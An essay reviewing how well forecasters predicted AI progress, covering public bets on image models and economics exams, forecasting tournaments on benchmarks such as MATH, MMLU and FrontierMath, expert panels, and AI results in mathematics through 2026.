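Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. After readers objected, Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, showed the images to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail,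 and none saw a farmer. When 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, they preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts, although Alexander had given Imagen a score of three and DALL-E 2 a score of zero. He withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

Other forecasters were also too optimistic. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 people forecast whether a model would win the bet during 2023 to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen of Surge AI. Their combined forecast was 90%, but no model did (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). That forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Prediction markets were less confident, at 62%, according to Alexander.

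Image models probably met the threshold around the end of 2024. Alexander later gave Imagen 3 three out of five, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four, using only four images per prompt. No independent judge confirmed either score. The result in June 2025 was much clearer because GPT-4o got all five scenes right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, allowing for a yellow tint when judging the basketball to be red.

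Vitor therefore expected slower progress than occurred, while the Metaculus forecasters, predicting the same five pictures, expected faster progress. Alexander won the bet, but his original guess of a few months was also wrong.

### What remains of the sceptics' argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had long argued that compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts, was central to intelligence and that the AI of the time lacked it. According to Surge AI's summary of his view, failures like DALL-E 2's meant that human-level AI would need fundamentally new approaches.

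The improvement since then came from less radical changes. DALL-E 2 worked from a compressed summary of the prompt, which captured the objects and colours but was less reliable about which colour belonged to which object. DALL-E 3 was trained on much more detailed captions, and GPT-4o generates images with the same network that processes language. These changes roughly match Alexander's 2022 guess that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems, although language models improved more than slightly.

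In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that the result showed mastery. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company could also train a model on similar scenes. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row, once drawing a two-headed bear and a bicycle with one wheel.

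Vitor had also come to think that counting the best of ten images made the AI's job too easy, as he wrote in a comment on Marcus's newsletter. A model that is right one time in five would produce at least one correct image in ten attempts about 89% of the time. The bet therefore tested whether a model could sometimes compose a scene, while Marcus asks whether it can do so reliably. GPT-4o's success at the first attempt resolves Vitor's worry for these five prompts, but is little evidence about others.

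Memorisation cannot explain all of the progress. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene with a scientist holding up a blue frisbee and a red basketball resting on it. In 2022 he had used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of image models' errors, because they kept drawing the astronaut on the horse. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted an image made with ChatGPT Images 2.0 that shows a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. The astronaut's toes grip oddly, but all the figures are in the right positions. One picture chosen for a blog does not give a success rate, but it would be hard to explain as a stored copy.

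The claim that models of this general kind could not learn to combine parts has held up poorly. Marcus's narrower point, that success on a few published prompts does not prove a general ability, still holds. In 2025, Alexander found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a scene with a fox wearing lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, but admitted he could not prove the comparison was right.

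Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, but he did not say how long a search could take and still count as easy, or how complicated a prompt could be. Nobody can score the prediction without limits on both, because someone can keep adding details to a prompt until any model fails.

### The bet on economics exams

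The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In January 2023 he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that AI would not soon do much better. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold. He agreed to give an AI of Barnett's choice one attempt at each of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, and to grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett would win $500 if the AI got an A on at least five. Barnett could appeal to another economist if a grade or an exam seemed unfair.

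Three months later, GPT-4 took the same labour economics midterm and scored 73. The cutoff for an A was 60, and only three students had scored higher. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He did not concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), he had made more than 20 public bets without losing one.

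Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, though friends told him it had not. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that he then gave GPT-4 a new exam and it earned another A. The exam bet already required recent exams, which guarded against memorisation, while the image bet had no such safeguard. High marks were also against Caplan's financial interest, so he is unlikely to have graded generously.

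GPT-4 got an A despite making a basic error in economics. On whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, it scored three points out of ten because it failed to apply supply and demand. It made up the marks elsewhere, with full scores on two questions about what particular authors had argued. A total score can hide such uneven performance, as can a pass on five prompts.

### Questions nobody asked

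None of the 32 survey milestones describes ChatGPT or DALL-E 2, two of the most important AI products of 2022. The milestones included telephone banking, answering factual questions, writing essays and writing Python, but not a single program that would do all of these in conversation. They also included generating video from a new angle, but not generating a picture from a written description. Both bets were made after the products they tested had come out.

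Grace and colleagues developed their questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers, so the gap probably reflects what the field was thinking about. Text-to-image systems did exist in 2016, when researchers presented one at ICML, one of the conferences whose authors the survey had contacted. It drew birds and flowers from captions, at 64 by 64 pixels. Elsewhere, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted on 1 January 2018 that a conversational agent able to keep track of long-term context without falling into repeated patterns would appear in the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and be in use by about 2025. His dates were close, if slightly late, but he did not describe an assistant that would also write essays and code.

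Forecasters' scores don't reflect developments that the survey left out. If the survey had also included questions about chat assistants and text-to-image systems, and respondents had given each a 10% chance of arriving by early 2023, their Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.25, no better than answering 50% to every question.

Adding only chat assistants and image generators to the survey's list would be unfair, because we now know they succeeded. A fair list would also include tasks that seemed just as plausible in 2016 but never happened, and forecasters would have scored better by giving those a low chance. Nobody can reconstruct such a list without hindsight. The survey's score therefore measures how well researchers dated the tasks on its list, not how well they foresaw which tasks would matter. The absence of chat assistants and image generators from the list suggests that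 they did not foresee the importance of those two.

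## Forecasting contests and panels on AI test scores

Scores on a fixed test are much less open to dispute than judgments of songs or drawings, so researchers have used benchmarks to compare groups of forecasters. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. Most later exercises found that forecasters had underestimated it, but the size of the error depended heavily on the forecasters and the test.

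### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Each forecaster gave a full probability distribution, so one can check their intervals as well as their central estimates. Prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark across all four years. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, which makes the average payment about $20 per question.

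| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been sound and the four questions independent, two or more misses would have happened about one time in twenty. The forecasters were not too low on everything, since resistance to altered pictures improved more slowly than they expected. Most of them made the same two large errors. One contestant, whose *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* covers the first round, missed badly on two questions and still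 finished 70th of 146, slightly above average. (That count is about twice Steinhardt's.)

When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Google's model Minerva raised it to 50.3%, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the correct answer would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The 38-point miss is weaker evidence than it looks because it depended so heavily on the date of one publication.

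The longer-range forecasts are better evidence that the group was too cautious. The forecasters had expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In 2022, AI came within two points of the forecast for 2025. By 2025, leading models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark.

Neither low pay, which might have made the forecasters careless, nor Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution they could enter, seems to explain the error on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, who used software without that limit. They forecast the MATH score for 2026 and gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50% by then. Eli Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest, thought a wider distribution might have included the MMLU result but very probably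 not the MATH result.

The forecasters had little to extrapolate from, because MATH was new and researchers had tried only a few models on it. But they could have looked at how scores had changed on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. A forecaster who knew of such cases would have had reason to give a similar jump on MATH a modest chance, even without knowing what would cause it.

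### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, and he later scored them against other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By the deadline, an OpenAI system built on GPT-4 had the best score on MATH, 69.6%, and GPT-4 itself had scored 86.4% on MMLU.

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were very similar but slightly higher, and he judged that the crowd had done slightly better.

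The paid forecasters on Hypermind did well on MATH this time, with a narrower range than Steinhardt's that still contained the result. On MMLU the result was again far outside their range. In July 2022, when their median forecast for a year ahead was 72.5%, Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two published models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. They had another month to revise their forecast after he published this. The second-round forecasts were much closer to the result on MATH than the first-round ones, but on MMLU the gap grew from about 10 points to about 14.

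Because Steinhardt had written down his reasons, he could also check whether he had been right by luck. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and thought it easy to imagine that they would add 14 points in total. He put the actual gain at 18 points, and afterwards guessed that it broke down like this:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Training the model on its own step-by-step solutions | 8 |
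| A larger model | 5 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4 |
| More training data overall | 2 |
| Less training on mathematics in particular | −1 |

He had foreseen most of these, but forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data too, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. The breakdown is his estimate, since OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4.

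The result also depended on the rules. The OpenAI researchers had another method that raised the score by about 10 points by picking the best of many attempted solutions, but it had used training data that the rules did not allow. If the rules had allowed it, the result would have been close to 80%, and forecasts that looked accurate would have looked somewhat too low. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code. One commenter objected that this should not count, because many competition problems become easy with a short program that tries a thousand possible answers.

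Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts, then the superforecasters from a separate tournament, and Hypermind's forecasters last. He ranked Metaculus, Hypermind and himself on the results of two questions. The other two groups had made forecasts for 2024, which could not yet be checked, so he compared them with what Metaculus was predicting for 2024 as of August 2023. The ranking raised his opinion of AI experts. A year earlier, he had thought, based on hallway conversations, that they underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters did. The experts he ranked had to write down numbers, with a little money at stake, and they did better than those conversations had led him to expect.

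### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the separate tournament. From June to October 2022, it asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts in one of those fields. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted what other participants would forecast.

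*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other to change its views materially in four months. Participants who commented on the announcement gave practical reasons. One said that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

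The organisers asked 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. One was about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Another was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

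| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, because any exact score would have had almost no chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average 50% over many questions, rather than being 90% for each result.

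The olympiad question should be considered separately, since it is in the table only because AI won gold by 2025. Otherwise it would still be open. On the three benchmarks alone, the average probabilities are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in 120, and as badly as the experts about one time in eight. But the same language models raised all three scores, so both results are weaker evidence of poor calibration than those odds suggest. The superforecasters were still clearly too cautious about these tests. The experts also erred toward caution, but three related questions cannot show that they were biased.

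In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva scored 50% at about the time these forecasts were due. The superforecasters raised their forecasts a good deal in the later stages, and one participant cited the outcome of Steinhardt's first round as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the revised forecasts were still too low.

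Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts did no better overall partly because of their forecasts about climate technology. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

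| Climate outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate experts are mostly different people, so the temperament of a single group doesn't explain this. People who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect more of it. If so, the AI experts forecast MATH and MMLU scores more accurately partly because their field happened to advance quickly.

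Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, which were to assume no change and to extrapolate the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works very well on such questions but would have done very badly on MATH. The overall result therefore does not show that simple methods would have done better on the AI questions.

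### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A very different group forecast the scores for the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its newsletter readers and X followers to enter a survey at the turn of the year and compete for places on a leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027. Nearly three-quarters of the 421 entrants said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, decades earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

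In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its reasoning model o3 that greatly changed some of the starting scores. The table gives both sets of scores.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
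| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, one was 7 points too high, and two were too low by 13 and 20 points. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", but it had first recorded the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The forecasts were still much better than those in Steinhardt's first round, even though AI scores on OSWorld and Cybench more than doubled within the year.

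The FrontierMath median was right partly by luck. People who answered before o3 came out had a median about 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% above it. The earlier group had not allowed for a jump like o3's, and the later group seems to have expected the pace to continue. Combining the two groups gave a median very close to the result. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test of o3, whereas the outcome was based on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

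Some entrants forecast scores on Cybench that were too low because they thought the benchmark was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others did so because they expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny, but companies reported them anyway.

For SWE-bench Verified, entrants pointed out that companies were working hard on this test and that scores tend to climb quickly to the top once they start rising. These were reasonable arguments, and Epoch AI was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably account for only 5–10% of the benchmark. Between them, the models Epoch AI had tested could solve 87% of the problems, but no single model could solve that many.

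The results are given to one decimal place, but they are less certain than that. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that a model starts with, and 1 matches human experts. The top score for 2025 comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on RE-Bench, and either of these leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

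Fewer than four in ten respondents also gave 80% intervals. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That is excellent calibration, although the OSWorld figure may date from before the correction, and respondents who gave intervals are likely to be more practised than those who didn't. The intervals for AI companies' revenue were much less well calibrated.

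The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 ranked entrants, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They beat most others on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress. Their colleague Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. Having a colleague judge the forecasts was not ideal, but outsiders can check most of the benchmark results.

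### Questions about risk levels

The survey also had four questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2023 scheme under which the company rated each kind of danger from its models as low, medium, high or critical. Entrants gave the probability that a rating would go up during 2025.

| Kind of danger | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | Yes |
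| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | Not scored |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the scheme in April 2025, so that question could not be scored. The Brier score for the other three is 0.26, a little worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if the medians had been well calibrated and the questions independent, there would have been about a 12% chance of all three ratings going up.

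Nearly all the penalty beyond chance comes from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high" rating required a model either to help an expert develop a novel threat or to give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many entrants thought that truly novel threats were beyond current models, and Epoch AI agrees. They also doubted that models could give much help to people with basic training, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could. Forecasters had to predict how OpenAI would rate its own model as well as what the model could do. OpenAI might raise a rating as a precaution, or delay raising it because a higher rating requires stronger safeguards, and either would make the rating a poor guide to the model's abilities.

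### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey that corrects several weaknesses of earlier ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, who answer five or six questions a month for at least three years. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, so they are not limited to people who publish machine-learning papers.

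Experts get about $167 for each survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and the most accurate can also win prizes. The prizes are based on scoring rules such as the Brier score, which reward honest answers. Each question includes past data and detailed rules for how it will be resolved. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

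For most questions about quantities, panellists give a median and the two values that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below and a 25% chance of exceeding. The researchers can then divide the spread of opinion into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

The spread in the panel's forecasts comes partly from each expert's own uncertainty and partly from disagreement between experts. Across the first three surveys, these accounted for 49% and 51% of the spread, so a reader who looks only at the panel's median misses two sources of doubt of about equal size.

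Recruitment is a weak point, as only about 7% of the people on the researchers' lists of experts took part, a lower share than in any of the AI Impacts surveys with a published response rate. People with ties to effective altruism were 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of leading AI companies were 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, which hardly changed the results. However, weighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure, such as how closely people follow the latest models.

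Some questions about the distant future have no outside source to settle them, so panellists predict how the panel will answer at that future date. These predictions are easy to misinterpret. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that it had misdescribed the answers to one such question, and the institute corrected the announcement and the report.

### Hard programming problems

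Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for 2030.

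The test is very small, however. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that it had 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. The expert median of 14% amounts to expecting two solved problems by the end of 2026. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the five-year error can also be described as an error of three problems.

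Todd, who has been on the panel since August 2025, gives a higher score of 53% by the end of that year, which would be eight of 15 problems. The sources do not explain the difference, and the set of problems changes over time. By either figure, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also much too low, though well above the panel's average. The panellists disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

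### Time horizons

Results on the panel's other important test of coding ability are lengths of time instead of marks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long its software tasks take human experts, then estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

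Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel answered two questions about this measure. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
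| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two medians. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Continuing at that pace from 1.5 hours in late April gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters had forecast. With one new model, most of that growth came in less than three weeks. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thought in October that this was on track. If he was right, simple trend extrapolation will have given a figure that was too low by nearly half.

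The same trend reaches the eight-hour mark in the second half of 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 is close to that, but the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037 both imply that progress would soon slow considerably, which it did not do in the first weeks after they answered.

### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and ranked the forecasters. In this ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But two of the five formal forecasts Todd made for the panel were also much too low, while the results for the other three fell within Todd's intervals.

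The 2022 tournament supports ranking experts above superforecasters on AI, since the experts assigned two and a half times as much probability to what happened. The panel supports this less clearly. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that experts tended to expect more progress where they disagreed. On time horizons, however, the superforecasters expected more progress and were closer to the trend. By 2026, superforecasters who had spent a year answering monthly questions about AI were no longer new to the subject.

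The AI Digest survey is an exception, at least on benchmarks, to Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress. Its entrants were mostly people who follow AI closely and expect a great deal from it, and their median forecasts for 2025 were too high on some measures and too low on others. Entrants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the scores no better than those who expected them later. Close attention to recent results may have mattered more than enthusiasm, but the groups were not randomly assigned, and they answered different questions in different years.

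Like most early tallies, Todd's comparison is also biased toward finding forecasts too low. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, while one that looked too high could still come true. This bias does not explain the error in the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, where the experts' figure for 2030 was out of date almost as soon as they gave it.

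## Forecasts about AI in mathematics

Forecasters' errors were larger in mathematics than in any other subject they were asked about. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers predicted when AI would reach several mathematical milestones, and AI reached most of them decades before the median predicted dates.

| Milestone | Survey | Expected wait | Median date | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best contestants in the Putnam | 2016 | 33.8 years | 2050 | about the end of 2025 |
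| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 43.4 years | 2059 | disputed |
| The same | 2023 | 22 years | 2045 | disputed |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 2023 | 27 years | 2050 | 2026 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | December 2024 | about 30 years | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The Putnam is a yearly contest of 12 problems for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, on which the best human score was 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year. But in December 2025 the start-up Axiom Math gave its system the new problems, and it produced computer-checked proofs for all 12, some of them after the contest's time limit. This was nine and a half years after the 2016 survey, a little over a quarter of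 the time the surveyed researchers had expected.

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. The median forecast for an AI solution moved from 2050 in the 2023 survey to about 2054 in the next one, although AI had become much better at mathematics in the 14 months between them. The change is small enough that a different sample of respondents or a different way of averaging could explain it. Still, the date did not move earlier, which suggests that few respondents took the recent progress as a sign that AI would soon solve open problems.

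If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median forecast of 27 years would still imply about a 7% chance of a solution within the three years it took.

### Olympiad gold

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored just enough for a gold medal. Both the superforecasters and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had given this less than a 10% chance.

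Two AI safety researchers had given probabilities for almost the same question in November 2021. Paul Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI would reach gold at the olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They had argued for years about how AI would progress. Christiano expected mostly gradual improvement, with past trends as a good guide and weaker systems changing the economy before much stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps that could not be predicted from trends. Their views implied similar predictions about most near-term events, so the olympiad was useful as one of the few questions on which they differed.

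The result only mildly favours Yudkowsky. Both thought the event unlikely, but he gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had been undecided between them should now favour his view by about two to one. Both forecasts scored very badly, with Brier scores of 0.85 for Christiano and at most 0.71 for Yudkowsky.

The path to the gold medal also looked fairly gradual. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold, although people first had to translate the problems into a formal language and one solution took three days. That result was good reason to expect gold soon. Yudkowsky gave the more accurate probability, but the last year of progress looked more like what Christiano had described.

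### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved about 2% of its problems. Mathematicians wrote new problems for the benchmark, and Epoch AI keeps them unpublished. Each has an answer that is hard to guess and that a program can check. About a quarter are near the level of an olympiad or a strong undergraduate course, half need graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter need a specialist.

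Epoch AI asked several prominent mathematicians for their opinions at the launch. Terence Tao of UCLA expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge said that getting even one right would be well beyond the systems of the time. Models were already solving a few, so Gowers was presumably thinking of the harder ones.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made its forecasts in the summer of 2025, when the record was 19%. These are the medians that Murphy and colleagues report:

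| Group | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Result | about 41% | 94% by September 2026 | |

The superforecasters' medians were close to the experts'. For the end of 2025, the experts' median was about 10 points too low, though the result was just inside the range to which the median expert gave a 50% chance. The AI Digest survey's median for the same date was almost exactly right. The longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. The median expert gave only a 25% chance that the score would be above 93% at the end of 2030, and AI passed 93% more than four years before then.

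Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and describes this as more bullish than most. The 2030 forecast was more bullish than most, but the 2026 forecast was more cautious than the typical expert's, since a straight line between the experts' medians gives 43% for the end of 2026. The actual result was almost three times Todd's 2026 figure, months before the end of that year.

Some panellists gave low forecasts because they thought the fastest progress was over or doubted that AI companies cared much about mathematics. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models would ever excel at it, arguing that advanced mathematics needs a creativity that cannot come from linguistic patterns. The optimists pointed to the older MATH benchmark, where scores had risen from 7% to 90% in three years. One of them thought a similar rise could take FrontierMath scores to 70% or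 80%, or higher, by 2028, but scores rose even faster than that.

### The open problems of 2026

Until 2026, AI had done little to solve famous open problems, which, unlike FrontierMath problems, had no known solutions. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the change to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

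The first Millennium problem that AI solved concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a smooth flow can, within a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

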